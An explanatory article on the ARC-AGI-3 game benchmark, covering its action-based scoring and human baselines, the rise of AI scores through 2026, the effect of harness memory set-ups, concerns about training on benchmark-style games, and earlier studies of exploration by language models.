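
Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. A random player wins the first level of a game called ls20 one time in 355. The designers required that random play not beat any level after the tutorial in a million steps. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes.

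### How the scoring works

The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public, who had one attempt and no training. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that matches the baseline scores 100%. One that takes 100 actions where people took 10 would score 1%, but the foundation stops a system once it uses five times the baseline, so its score on a level is either zero or at least 4%.

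Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level six has six times the weight of level one, so a system that completes only level one, the tutorial, can score at most 1/21, or 4.8%, for the game. The total score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the test measures environment steps and ignores computing.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of those attempts that the average tester would score 48%. Because the baseline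 leaves out people who got stuck, a score of 100% is far better than typical human play.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives official scores. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The adapter set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | Adapter set-up |
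|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best of four models at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The scores at launch were so low that the models must have failed most of the tutorials or wasted many moves on them. StochasticGoose, a small network from Tufa Labs with no knowledge of language, had done better in a 2025 preview contest, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and succeeded largely by trying as many promising actions as possible until something worked. The comparison is rough because the preview games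 were not the final ones, but at that stage knowledge of text seemed to help very little.

Tufa Labs then switched to language models. By June 2026 it was leading the foundation's public contest. Its program used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, which played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that the team found that the tools it had built by hand made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with a score of 72.56%. Contest entries must run offline, so they cannot call the largest commercial models.

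GPT-6 Astra was the first model to beat the human baseline on almost every level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapter set-up at the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought the systems would need much more exploration.

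### When familiar games misled the models

The failures in the spring help explain what changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays, which coding agents searched for patterns and people used to check the findings. Both models usually identified what a key did. In a game about dipping a container in paint to reproduce a target picture, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined these observations into a plan.

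The models also kept mistaking new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about key combinations, as if it were Breakout, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply. The people who saw spikes drawn as ice cream lost attempts in the same way.

Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The assumption was close enough to the real rule to win that level, but the model carried it into the second level, where the difference mattered, and never recovered. Training with outcome rewards has the same weakness, because it rewards a win even when the idea behind it is wrong.

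### Writing down the rules

Astra's notes resembled a program. They recorded where objects were, how long each moving part was and which cell to click for each operation. In a game with extendable arms, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it turned some of the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

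A short rule saves actions because it covers situations the player has not yet seen. Suppose four keys move a piece around an empty grid of 64 by 64 cells. A learner that treats every position as a separate case has to try 16,384 combinations of position and key. A player who guesses that each key moves the piece one cell in a fixed direction can test the guess in four moves, then watch for exceptions such as walls. Once the player knows the rules, they can plan the rest of the level without trying more moves. ARC Prize saw this pattern in the results, where models either failed to grasp a game or, once they had grasped it, finished in about as many moves as a person.

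When Astra had a sandbox for running code, it wrote programs that encoded the rules. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what the game did. These runs measure the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no such tools.

The best argument that reasoning is the useful prior comes from comparing the spring models with the autumn ones. GPT-5.5 already knew far more facts about games than any of the human testers, and those facts misled it. More facts would help with almost nothing in the hidden games, yet the score rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months in the same set-up. The models seem to have become better at proposing rules, testing them in few actions, dropping those that fail and planning with the rest.

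*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open language model, tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agent is not trained on the test games and has no learned exploration policy. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. One of Frieder's entries also swapped in weights trained by reinforcement learning on earlier recordings, so prompting and note-taking may not fully explain the results. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices, not any single component.

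The notes are only partial evidence of how Astra works, since much of its reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the result as a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also wrote that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he expects problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

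### Why the two set-ups differ so much

Everything the model learns about a game is in its context, so it loses some of that learning when part of the context is deleted. When OpenAI examined the standard set-up in July, it found that the model's private reasoning was discarded after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes, and that the oldest messages were dropped once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

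These gains led Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, to credit Astra's 99.9% to its harness, the program that passes moves and messages between a model and a game. The scores do not support that as a full explanation, because Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. In the standard set-up, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol, so the model mattered as well as its memory.

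The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike the harnesses that researchers built around a few public games early in 2026. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% was partly due to a strategy that people had designed for that kind of game.

In the standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, the score with effort set to "none". Long private reasoning before each move was apparently not essential, provided that the model had a continuous record of its own play. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

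The scoring formula may make the gap between the set-ups look larger than the difference in actions. A player who finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. A player who matched the baseline on some levels and failed the rest could get the same score, so the score alone cannot distinguish a slightly slow learner from one that often gets stuck.

The adapter result is more relevant to how few actions a model needs, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface. The Decoder reports that Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use its own settings, but accepts this as long as the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

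### What the action count leaves out

Astra took few actions but used a lot of computing. The run in which it beat the baseline on 96% of levels cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The human testers cost the foundation about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The larger omission is the training that produced the ability. OpenAI has not disclosed how many games or puzzles Astra trained on, or how many attempts it made at them. This matters because, as the foundation explained in the spring, a company can have a model generate millions of new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although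 the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the test's name.

The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to train for in advance, because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. But the format has been public since the 2025 preview, and anyone can write thousands of turn-based games on a coloured grid. If a company trained a model on such games, a low action count at test time would result from a very large number of practice attempts. The model would still have learned each hidden game without having seen it before, which is useful to anyone who wants it to learn another game of that type in few actions. But the result would be weaker evidence of a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

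People also bring experience that isn't counted, as the experiments with masked games showed. But a developer can choose a model's training with the test in mind, whereas the human testers were not trained for grid puzzles. The scores alone can't show how much of a model's performance comes from general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. Results in a game with a very different format would help answer this. OpenAI points to a run where Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players had written a great deal about the original.

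The games also have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, as ARC Prize points out, which makes them simpler in this respect than most real tasks. If a key moves a piece left once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one observation can be enough to learn what the key does there. When outcomes depend on chance, a learner has to repeat its trials. For example, if one button succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, then after one press of each, the better button will be ahead only 36% of the time. The two will be tied 48% of the time, and the worse button will be ahead 16% of the time.

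### Earlier tests of exploration

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) reported a well-known negative result on choices between buttons like these. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose repeatedly among a few options with random rewards, with the whole history in the prompt. The models often settled on one option too early or spread their choices without learning from the results. The only configuration that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 reasoning step by step, with the raw history replaced by a summary of how often it had tried each option and the rewards it had received from each.

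That exception fits the later results, since the format of a model's record of its experience made a large difference in both cases. But Astra's scores do not overturn the 2024 finding, because the three models are several generations old and ARC-AGI-3 tests deducing fixed rules, a different skill from estimating uncertain payouts.

*BALROG* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six existing games and game collections, including BabyAI, Crafter and NetHack. The models of the time had some success in the simple ones and made almost no progress in NetHack. Some ate spoiled food in NetHack although they could say, when asked, that it was dangerous, which is further evidence that the models did not fail for lack of facts.

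Newer models play much better. OpenAI reports that Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Sol has also beaten the first stages of Baba Is You, the puzzle game that one of BALROG's tests is based on. Written guides exist for both games, so these results are weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar tasks than the ARC-AGI-3 scores.
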